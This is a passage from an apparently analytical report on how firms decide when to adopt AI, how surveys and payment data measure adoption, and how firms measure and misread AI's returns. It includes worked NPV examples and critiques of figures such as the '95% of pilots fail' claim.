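Integration requires a large outlay that the firm can't recover, so waiting may be right in this case. But the 13-fold fall is in the price of using the model, which is usually a small part of the cost. If model use during set-up and testing made up a tenth of the retailer's $1.0m, a 13-fold fall in its price would cut the total by only about 9%. Cheaper tokens alone don't reduce the cost of retraining staff and connecting the order and billing records. That cost could fall if AI took over much of the integration work, and a firm that expects this has a better reason to wait.

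The greater risk is that the firm builds its system around a model that soon goes out of date. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. A leading model version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Model developers stopped serving versions after a median of sixteen months.

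Integrations become useless more slowly than the loss of share suggests. The market was growing so fast that the typical leading version still on sale a year later earned about as much as before. Buyers on OpenRouter can also switch models by changing one line of text, but Zhang and colleagues expect companies with tested integrations to move more slowly. For such companies, the sixteen months matter more. The retailer would need two and a half years to recover its outlay, so it would probably have to change models at least once before then.

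How much this matters depends on how much work the retailer has to repeat. Spending another $0.5m at the end of the second year would cut the project's NPV at a 10% discount rate from about $0.46m to $0.04m, while spending another $0.1m would cut it to about $0.37m.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models this choice. A firm can deploy AI in full now, run a pilot or wait. In the next period it sees how much AI has improved, and if it hasn't already deployed, it decides whether to do so. A system installed now earns money in both periods but captures only a share $\rho$ of the improvement. If AI's capability rises from $m_0$ to $M$, the installed system works as if capability were

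$$m_0 + \rho(M - m_0)$$

A pilot earns nothing directly but makes the firm better at using whatever model comes next. The table shows what each choice is worth in some of Tewari's examples, in arbitrary units, with today's capability set to 1.

| Expected capability next period | Share of improvement captured ($\rho$) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
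| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it can raise the value of the pilot more than that of full deployment. When expected capability is 1.8, deploying now is worth more than the pilot if the system captures more than about 48% of the improvement. When expected capability is 2.4, the system has to capture more than about 73%. So a firm can be more optimistic about AI than its competitors and still have good reason to commit later.

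These numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The model probably understates the case for delay in one respect, because it gives a firm that deploys late only one period to earn back the full cost. It also treats the ability to swap AI models as free, although building a system that allows this takes extra work. Still, the main conclusion, that a firm has much less reason to wait if it can change AI models cheaply, seems sound.

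### What does waiting cost?

The simple rule counts only the first year's benefit as lost, but a firm that waits also starts learning later. The retailer's yearly gains rise from $0.2m to $0.5m and then $0.6m as its staff learn the system. If the system will be obsolete after year four regardless of when the retailer installs it, starting a year late costs $0.2m in year one, $0.3m in year two and $0.1m in year three. The outlay then has to fall by about 46% for the delay to pay, compared with 10% if the retailer lost only the first year's $0.2m.

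Once the system is in use, the retailer collects records of the questions customers ask and the answers staff had to correct, which it can use to test any later model. A pilot on one type of query would supply some of these records at a fraction of the cost of full deployment, which is a reason to prefer a pilot to waiting.

A firm that waits may also lose customers. In the $1m example, suppose a year's delay sends some customers to a competitor for good and lowers profit by $50,000 in that year and every year after. At a 10% discount rate, the outlay would then have to fall by 75%, rather than 20%, for waiting to break even. If the customers come back as soon as the firm catches up, it would have to fall by only 25%. So a firm that claims it would lose too much money by waiting needs to show that its customers wouldn't return.

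### Do firms wait for better models?

There is little direct evidence that firms postpone AI projects because they expect better models. Tewari cites a 2026 working paper in which Gandhi and others found that firms whose staff were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after a widely used AI assistant came out in late 2022. Gandhi and others attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait. But the finding concerns investment in general. A firm might have spent more on AI while putting off a new office because it no longer knew how many people it would employ.

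*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues), found that the release of ChatGPT widened exposed firms' credit spreads, the extra interest they pay to borrow, even as their share prices rose. Spreads widened by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The study argues that ChatGPT gave these firms a real option to restructure their workforce. Investors seem to have thought the option was valuable and risky, but that doesn't show when firms will use it. The increase in borrowing costs is too small to explain much delay, since adding 0.08 points to the discount rate would lower the NPV of the retailer's project by only about $3,000.

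Firms postpone some AI spending for reasons other than price. The research firm Forrester predicted that companies would delay about 25% of their planned AI spending for 2026 by a year, according to Idaho Business Review's *Business leaders agree AI is the future* (2025). The reported reasons were disappointing returns and how slowly people change the way they work. Better models might improve returns, but a firm whose staff adapt slowly gains little by starting later.

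Firms can also respond to rapid progress by making sure they can switch AI products later. Constellation Research's *Here's what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far*, which gives one analyst's impressions of the first half of 2026, reports that buyers wanted "optionality" because they didn't want to risk a wrong choice while AI and its suppliers were changing so quickly. This fits the theory, since a firm that can replace the model later has much less reason to wait.

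## How many firms use AI, and how much do they use it?

Estimates of AI use at American firms differ by a factor of four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) for their jobs. In a survey of executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce.

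### Counting firms, jobs or people

The surveys would give different adoption rates even if everyone answered accurately, because they measure adoption differently. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 210 each, for a total of 3,000 employees. Twelve of the small firms and six of the large ones use AI, and half the employees at those 18 firms use it themselves. The adoption rate is then 18% of firms, or 46% if each firm is weighted by its number of employees, while 23% of employees use AI themselves.

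Employment in the US is even more concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. Allen therefore thinks the biggest reason the surveys disagree is probably that they count different things and sample different groups.

Census results published a few weeks later suggest that this explains less of the gap than Allen thought. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed an AI supplement to the Census survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. The share of firms using AI is again 18%. Weighting firms by employment raises it to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and the executives' survey.

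Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The executives saw a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and their firm counted as a user if it used any of them. A list reminds people of technologies they might otherwise forget. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about the previous two weeks. Counting only large language models lowers the executives' figure from 78% to 54%, still well above 32%.

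Survey results also depend on who answers. About 10–11% of the Census respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI, but even if all of those businesses did, the Census share would rise only to about 29%. Executives may know more about their firms, though Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report using AI. Another weakness is that only around 10% of businesses answered the Census supplement. The Bureau adjusts for the state, industry and size of businesses that don't reply, but it can't adjust for their interest in AI.

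The highest adoption figures come from surveys that are not designed to represent all firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. The 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with revenue above $1bn.

### A series with two breaks

The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. At first it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025.

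The Census Bureau's earlier question about AI use confused some respondents. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an article by the corporate card provider Ramp, quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents in interviews first answered no but turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. In November 2025 the Bureau therefore began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped to about 17%.

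Almost all of that jump came from the change in wording. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so no period has answers to both versions of the question. But under the old wording the share had risen by only 3.9 points in a year, and at that rate it would have risen by less than half a point in six weeks. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the change in wording for nearly two years of growth. The new wording also affected some industries far more than others, raising the share by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services.

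Under the new wording, use has risen steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data, gives 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026.

The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order on the government's terminology. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. The next two readings were 24.2% and, for the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0%. The share fell by 1.4 points between two surveys early in 2026 when the wording hadn't changed, so any effect of the new term is so far too small to distinguish from normal variation.

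Willison also updated a September 2025 chart from the investment company Apollo, which showed the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI slipping from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the broader question, the share rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The change of wording makes it impossible to tell whether the dip was real, but the dip clearly wasn't the start of a lasting decline. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the October figures were between 21% and 24%.

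### Firms that use AI and workers who use it

The Census survey counts a firm as a user whether it writes the occasional advertisement with AI or processes every order with it. The survey's supplement asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, although manufacturers and retailers have many of their costs there.

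The supplement also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms said they did, compared with 18% that reported using AI in a business function. According to TinyFish's *ai diffusion through two channels*, a commentary on the paper, 14.4% of firms reported both, 6.8% reported only use by workers and 2.5% reported only use by the firm.

Some of the mismatch comes from timing, because the question about workers covered six months and the question about the firm only two weeks. But part of it is real, because a department head may use a chatbot that the firm never adopted, or the firm may run an AI system that no employee sees. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) suggests the same two explanations for Europe, where surveys of firms and workers also give different results. In Slovenia, firms reported using AI about as often as firms in Germany and Austria did, but workers used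 generative AI only about half as often as the firms' answers would imply.

Businesses in the United States seem to underreport their workers' use of AI. According to the Census Bureau's supplement, the firms where workers use AI employ 41% of the workforce. In the survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it, which is implausible because *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of workers use it within most occupations and tasks. The two surveys don't cover quite the same people, because the Census Bureau leaves out government and farms. Still, the person who fills in the form for a business probably often doesn't know whether colleagues use AI.

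Most AI use at work is light. Only 12% of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025, less than a third of those who used it at all. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

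AI use can grow even when the number of firms using it does not. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines account records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot sold to large organisations. Usage grew quickly up to March 2026, partly because new firms signed up and partly because existing customers used it more. The Census survey would normally capture only the growth from new firms.

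### What payments show

Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know or remember. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in a given month if it paid any amount for an AI product through Ramp's cards or bill-payment service. In September 2026, 55.9% of the more than 85,000 businesses in its data were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. The share was 56.8% in Ramp's next monthly update.

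These records miss a good deal of AI use. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that they leave out free tools and AI features built into other software. They also leave out tools that employees pay for themselves. But they count a subscription as adoption even if nobody uses it.

Ramp's share is more than twice the Census Bureau's, even though the Census Bureau counts free use and Ramp doesn't. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers, who have chosen an online platform to manage their spending, are keener on new technology than most businesses. The gap also appears within industries, so a larger share of technology companies can't fully explain it. In retail, 49.9% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI in September, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives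 about 14% for May. In finance and insurance, the figures are 73.7% and 33.9%. National use rose by only about five points between those dates, so the difference in timing probably explains little of the gap.

Ramp's figure is the share of its own customers that pay for AI, although the FRED Blog describes it as the share of "all businesses". The trend is more useful than the level, but it could mislead if the mix of customers changes. Ramp's data covered more than 70,000 businesses in early summer and more than 85,000 by the autumn.

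Ramp's data are most valuable for showing how much firms spend. In August 2026, the median firm that paid for AI spent $14.74 per employee a month, enough to buy the retailer's $30 chatbot licence for about half of its staff. The median was $740 in the top tenth of paying firms and $8,568 in the top hundredth, nearly 600 times the overall median. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported a similar spread earlier in the summer, with medians of about $11, $611 and $7,450. All three figures rose again in September.

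### Why a few firms drive the total

Suppose 1,000 firms pay for AI and each has 100 employees. Ten of them spend what Ramp's top 1% spent in August, the next 90 spend what its top 10% spent, and the other 900 spend what the median firm spent.

| Firms | Monthly spending per employee | Total monthly spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heaviest users | $8,568 | $8.57m | 52% |
| Next 90 | $740 | $6.66m | 40% |
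| Other 900 | $14.74 | $1.33m | 8% |
| All 1,000 | $166 on average | $16.56m | 100% |

If the ten heaviest users raise their spending by 20%, total spending grows by about 10%, even if the other 990 firms change nothing. If the 900 ordinary firms all double their spending, the total grows by only 8%. If another 100 firms start paying for AI at the typical rate, the number of adopters grows by 10% but total spending grows by less than 1%.

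This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the median Ramp publishes for each group as an average. Many of the 900 firms would spend more than $14.74, and a few of the top ten might spend far more than $8,568. Firms also differ in size, and a heavy spender with 20 employees adds little to the total. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* states that the top 1% accounts for the vast majority of model developers' revenue from businesses, which would make spending even more concentrated than in the example.

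Such a small group is also hard to measure. Ramp first put August's figure for the top 1% at $7,205 and later raised it 19% to $8,568.

### What a forecaster can use

The Census series is the best guide to how many firms start using AI, since it is the only one that samples businesses of every size across nearly the whole economy. However, its usable history effectively begins only in November 2025. The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports on a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that checked these answers. In late 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% then did. Businesses had been too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than 25% and it grew by 14%. Their expectations may therefore help predict AI use over the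 next two quarters, but they don't cover later years.

A diffusion curve, the usually S-shaped path of a technology's use over time, depends heavily on how use is measured. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, if $s$ is the share of firms using the technology, $\ln\big(s/(1-s)\big)$ rises in a straight line. The Census share implies that this quantity rose by about 0.5 a year between November 2025 and October 2026. If that continued and every firm eventually used AI, half of all firms would be using it by around the end of 2028. In the executives' survey, firms using AI already employed more than three-quarters of the workforce in 2025, so by the same method, AI's spread would look nearly complete.

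Allen regards the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at their jobs. The figure can't rise much further, so it will be of little use for predicting growth. The survey of individuals is better for predicting how many people will use AI at work, and its question about daily use gives some idea of how heavily they use it. But that question doesn't distinguish people who ask a chatbot one thing a day from people who give it most of their work.

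To forecast AI suppliers' revenue, analysts need to know how much the heaviest users spend, which only payment data show. Analysts predicting what will change at an ordinary firm should start from the median firm's spending, then allow for free use, which payment data don't capture.

None of the published shares measure how many firms stop using AI, as some Spanish manufacturers did with robots. The share rises by two points whether 5% of firms start using AI and 3% stop, or 2% start and none stop. The Census Bureau could probably find out how many stop, because it contacts the same businesses every 12 weeks for a year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

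## How do firms measure what AI returns, and where do the measures mislead?

Many firms began by measuring how much their employees used AI, because use is much easier to count than gains. They tracked the share of employees who logged in each month or the number of tokens they consumed, because suppliers' billing records show both. These figures have some value, since an unused licence can't pay for itself. But tokens are a cost, and a firm that treats high token use as an achievement gives its staff a reason to waste them.

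### Tokens as a score

In 2026 a Meta employee built a ranking of colleagues by the number of tokens they used. It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend", but did not record what the tokens produced. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees left AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) running for hours to raise their totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4m at $5 per million tokens.

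Meta's management hadn't commissioned the ranking, and its creator took it down two days after the press reported on it. But staff had reason to care about their totals because Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon told staff token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but that several worried managers were watching anyway. The article cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

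Some executives openly set targets for how much AI employees use. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so it gains from such a target whether or not the tokens make the engineer more productive.

### Finished tasks, quality and staff

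Cost per finished task is closer to a measure of results. The firm adds up the cost of tokens, staff time spent checking and redoing failed work, then divides by the number of tasks completed to an acceptable standard. Estrada (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has similarly suggested looking at useful results rather than cost per token. OpenAI presumably has an interest in turning customers' attention away from token prices, but the advice is sound, because a cheap model that fails half the time can cost more per finished task than an expensive one.

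The comparison overstates the savings if the AI gets the easy work. Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples receives 1,000 queries. The 600 easy ones cost $3 each in staff time and the 400 hard ones cost $8, for an average of $5. An AI system takes over the easy ones at $0.50 each, including the cost of checks. Against the average cost, it seems to save $2,700. The true saving is $1,500, because staff would have answered the easy queries for $3 each. A manager can also inflate the results by loosening the definition of "finished". For example, a system that makes customers give up will score well if a query counts as finished when the customer stops replying.

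To measure quality, firms score a sample of the output or track error rates and customer ratings. These measures easily miss rare, expensive mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, a reviewer who reads 200 answers has an 82% chance of seeing none. Yet at that rate, a retailer that handles 100,000 queries a year would lose $200,000 a year if each serious error costs $2,000. A team can also raise its score by choosing which answers to submit, so the reviewer should draw the sample at random.

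Another measure is the number of staff a firm didn't have to hire. If the retailer planned to hire 20 people at $72,000 each and hired 15, it might credit AI with saving $360,000. But a manager who needs only 15 people can inflate the saving by planning for 20, and the retailer may have hired fewer people because it had less work. Forecasts of staff savings have also been too high. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that only 14% reported a year later that it had.

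### From hours saved to profit

Hours saved is probably the most tempting measure because it converts easily into money. A firm asks staff how much time the tool saves them and multiplies the answer by their hourly cost.

People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned whether 16 programmers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the error in the programmers' estimates is still a good reason not to base a business case on the time employees say they save.

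Suppose the retailer has timed the work properly and found that its chatbot saves 5% of working hours. It has 200 licensed staff, who each work 1,800 hours a year and cost $40 an hour. The table shows each step from the time saved to profit, using hypothetical figures.

| Step | Hours a year | Effect on yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Time the chatbot saves (5% of 360,000 hours) | 18,000 | |
| Time spent checking and correcting its output | −6,000 | |
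| Of the remaining 12,000 hours: less overtime, at $40 an hour | 3,000 | +$120,000 |
| Of the remaining 12,000 hours: extra work, worth $20 an hour in profit | 6,000 | +$120,000 |
| Of the remaining 12,000 hours: idle time | 3,000 | $0 |
| Errors that nobody catches | | −$40,000 |
| Licences | | −$72,000 |
| Integration and training, spread over several years | | −$60,000 |
| Total | | +$68,000 |

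The supplier could truthfully say that the chatbot saves 18,000 hours, worth $720,000, for licences that cost a tenth as much. But the retailer's profit rises by $68,000, which is a respectable ROI of about 52% on the licences and integration but less than a tenth of the advertised saving.

The result depends most on what staff do with the time they save. The example values extra work at half the cost of an hour, because staff were presumably doing the most valuable work already. If that extra work never happens and the 6,000 hours become idle as well, the retailer loses $52,000 a year. This could easily happen, because five percent of an eight-hour day is only 24 minutes, probably spread across the day, and a manager can't cut a twentieth of a position. Someone has to rearrange shifts or assign more work before the saving shows up in the accounts. Idle time may still help if it makes staff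 less tired or less likely to quit, but a time survey wouldn't capture that either.

The allowance for checking may be about right. The newsletter Stranger Than cites a Workday study of 3,200 leaders in which 37% of AI productivity gains were lost immediately. That figure is only a rough guide, because it is self-reported and Workday sells software for managing staff.

Losses along this chain could explain why 80% of respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said AI had improved their own productivity, while only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. Finance chiefs also report larger productivity gains than their firms' revenue and employment figures imply, according to Fortune (2026).

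### What would have happened without AI?

A firm's owners ultimately care about revenue and profit, which the accounts already record, but the accounts don't show why either one changed. If the retailer earns about $5m a year and its profit normally varies by 10%, a gain of $68,000 can't be distinguished from the usual swing of $500,000. Managers can exploit this ambiguity. If the marketing and sales teams each credit their own AI tool with the same sale, the claimed gains can add up to more than the firm's total growth.

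To find the effect of AI, a firm has to estimate what would have happened without it. It needs a baseline, meaning a measurement from before the AI arrived, and a comparison group that doesn't have the AI. If $A$ is the average result of the teams with AI and $B$ that of the teams without it, the estimated effect is:

$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

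Suppose the retailer's teams with AI go from handling 10 queries an hour to 12. Over the same months, teams without it go from 10 to 11, because the firm fixed a faulty product that had caused many difficult complaints. The AI added one query an hour, but a firm that only compared the AI teams with their own baseline would have credited it with two.

In a staged roll-out, the firm introduces the AI to a few teams at a time and uses the teams still waiting as the comparison group, so every team eventually gets the tool. The order should be random, because letting the most eager teams go first would bring back the selection problem that affected the ERP studies.

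Probably few firms do this, some of them for good reasons. A small firm may have only one team, with no other to compare it with. A large one gives up months of gains at the teams that wait, and the supplier may replace the model before the trial ends. Many firms also never recorded how long the work took before AI. Others train staff and redesign the work while introducing AI. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of such complementary investments.

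The comparison group may also be using AI already. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that workers used personal AI tools at over 90% of the companies surveyed, although only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. If the retailer's waiting teams quietly use their own chatbots, the official one will look less useful than it is.

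Protiviti's *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* (2026) found that 64% of finance organisations have a formal approach to measuring ROI across their technology investments. However, a formal approach may be no more than a standard spreadsheet filled with managers' estimates, and many firms skip the post-audit that would test those estimates.

The timing of reviews also matters. *Why the AI Boom Is Running Into a Cost Reckoning* (Dhar, 2026), a post by an IBM consulting executive, advises firms to track returns every three to six months and to reject any use of AI that can't return 2.5 to 3 times its cost. Frequent checks help catch waste, but a firm that expected the full return at the first review would cancel projects with slow returns, such as the retailer's $1.0m customer-service system, much as it would under a short payback rule.

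### Did finance chiefs switch from productivity to profit?

Several commentators wrote in 2026 that firms had stopped accepting productivity as evidence that AI pays and now wanted profit. The main source for this claim is Futurum Group's *Enterprise AI ROI Shifts as Agentic Priorities Surge* (2026), a press release about a survey by a technology research firm. The share of respondents who named productivity as their leading measure of ROI fell from 23.8% to 18.0%, while the share who named direct financial impact nearly doubled to 21.7%.

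The respondents were 830 IT decision-makers, however, so the survey can't show what finance chiefs prefer. The new survey also split an earlier option, "overall financial performance", into revenue growth, which 10.6% chose, and profitability, which 11.1% chose. Each attracted about as many people as the old option had. People tend to spread their answers across the options they see, so the split could account for much of the rise. Another 19.2% chose efficiency, which is close to productivity in meaning, and efficiency and productivity together still had 37.2%, well ahead of the financial measures.

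Surveys of finance leaders are more mixed. In December 2025, CFOs surveyed by PYMNTS most often cited customer experience and profit margins as measures of generative AI's ROI, and fewer cited headcount cuts. When Bain asked CFOs about their biggest success with AI, 48% named speed and 34% named savings in headcount or cost. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 204 finance leaders in March and found that 45% of AI investments in finance departments leaned towards productivity. These answers are compatible with growing interest in profit, but hardly with a complete switch to it.

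Firms that insist on financial proof may fund what they can measure rather than what pays best. Challapally and colleagues asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 of AI spending among departments. Sales and marketing received the most, though the report puts their share at about half in one passage and 70% in another. The researchers attribute this to sales and marketing results being easy to count, such as product demonstrations. A head of procurement asked how to justify a tool that helps a team work faster but doesn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs. Yet some of the largest savings in the report came from back-office work, including $2–10m a year from ending outsourcing contracts. These are selected successes, so they don't prove that back-office AI pays better in general, but they suggest that financial scrutiny can steer AI spending towards the wrong departments without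 reducing it.

### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

The most widely repeated figure about AI returns comes from the same MIT report, which stated in July 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Estrada's article *MIT report* (2025) helped spread the figure under a headline about failing pilots, but gave a different sample of 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees. It also described the successful 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth, a test that cost-cutting projects would fail because they aren't meant to raise revenue.

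The report's own figures tell a less dramatic story:

| Type of AI tool | Organisations that investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95% is the share of organisations that hadn't successfully implemented a task-specific tool, and most of them had never piloted one. Among all organisations that ran a pilot, about a quarter succeeded, though this estimate is rough because sample sizes vary between categories. The 95% figure also excludes general-purpose chatbots, which 40% of organisations had implemented.

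The report also defines success in more than one way. A note counts a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and says the researchers measured ROI six months after the pilot. The report acknowledges that this window may understate success. Large companies in the study took at least nine months to go from pilot to full implementation.

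More seriously, its summary treats "no measurable" effect on profit as "zero return". A firm that never measured its baseline can't show a return even if it has one. Deloitte's *As AI enters a new phase, CFOs gather useful intelligence* reports that only 17% of finance leaders say AI has already delivered clear, measurable value. That figure also doesn't show whether the rest got no value or couldn't measure it.

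msukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist, objects that the report supports NANDA's own agenda. It concludes that firms need AI agents that learn and work together through shared standards, and NANDA is developing such a standard. The critic nonetheless considers the method sound, with significant limitations. That seems fair to the interviews, which are informative about why people abandon clumsy tools, but too kind to the 95%.

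Other counts are far higher. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the technology consultancy ISG, found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, double the share in 2024. This figure isn't representative either, because ISG counted uses that firms had made a priority, which are more likely to succeed.

A second popular statistic comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year, and the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, the small trials that test whether an idea works. These figures are best estimates from about 1,000 people surveyed in October and November 2024, so they reflect firms' experience with models that are now more than two years old.

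The rise from 17% to 42% in the share of firms abandoning most of their AI trials may exaggerate the change, because a small increase in a firm's abandonment rate can push it past one half. If three firms scrap 40%, 45% and 48% of their trials one year and 52%, 55% and 58% the next, the average rises by only about 11 points, but the share abandoning most of their trials goes from zero to 100%. Deployment was also growing. In the same survey, 60% of organisations investing in AI had put generative AI into use, compared with the 47% that had expected to a year earlier.

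In June 2025, Gartner predicted that firms would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Nobody can check this forecast yet, so it shouldn't appear in a list of failures that have already happened.

### When an abandoned pilot is worth its cost

Even an accurate abandonment rate is a poor measure of returns, because firms run pilots to find out whether to spend more. Suppose the retailer has 20 ideas for AI systems. Each would cost $1.0m to deploy, and a $20,000 pilot would show whether it works. If only one works, with an NPV of $0.46m, the retailer spends $0.4m on pilots, abandons 19 of them and still gains $60,000. If four worked, each with the same NPV, it would gain about $1.4m while abandoning 80% of its pilots.

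This depends on pilots being cheap and informative. At $100,000 each, the 20 pilots would cost $2m, and the retailer would lose heavily at the lower success rate. It would also lose if it deployed the bad ideas anyway. Deloitte recommends giving each pilot a fixed amount of staff time and computing, then reviewing the results before releasing more money, which limits the cost of a bad idea.

Some abandoned projects were surely badly chosen. S&P Global found that 54% of organisations with below-average failure rates considered whether they had the necessary data when choosing projects, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates. A firm can check whether it has the data before starting a pilot. Pilots that nobody ends can also be a problem. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) describes a later S&P survey in which many projects remained stuck in limited deployment,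 although respondents thought most were delivering value. Such projects aren't counted as abandoned, but they keep taking staff and money that the firm could use for a better idea.

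## What effects have firms that adopted AI seen?

By the end of 2025, most executives saw little or no effect of AI on their firms' productivity, and the average gain was probably below 1%. They expected more from 2026 onwards. Studies based on payroll records, factory data or company accounts instead of executives' impressions mostly found no gain or an early loss, but some of them describe much older kinds of AI.

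### Finance chiefs' answers imply less than they report

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, which covered 734 finance executives, mostly CFOs, at American companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Each executive estimated how the firm's use of AI had changed its output per worker, revenue, employment and other outcomes over the past 12 months, and how it would change them over the next 12. They chose from ranges such as "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", which the researchers converted to midpoints.

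This gives two measures of the effect on labour productivity. One is the executive's direct answer about output per worker. The other is the gain implied by the answers on revenue and employment:

$$\Delta \ln (Y/L)^{AI} = \Delta \ln Y^{AI} - \Delta \ln L^{AI}$$

where $Y$ is revenue, $L$ is the number of employees, and the superscript marks changes that the executive attributes to AI. If the retailer from the earlier examples credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer staff, its implied gain is about 1.5%.

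| Average gain in labour productivity from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Most firms were below these averages. Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026) shows that at least three-quarters of firms had an implied gain of zero or less in 2025, and at least half expected the same for 2026. The main paper gives "median" implied gains for 2026 of 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at firms with 500 or more employees, but these are almost certainly means, because the appendix puts the median for the whole sample at zero.

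### Is the gap due to delay or optimism?

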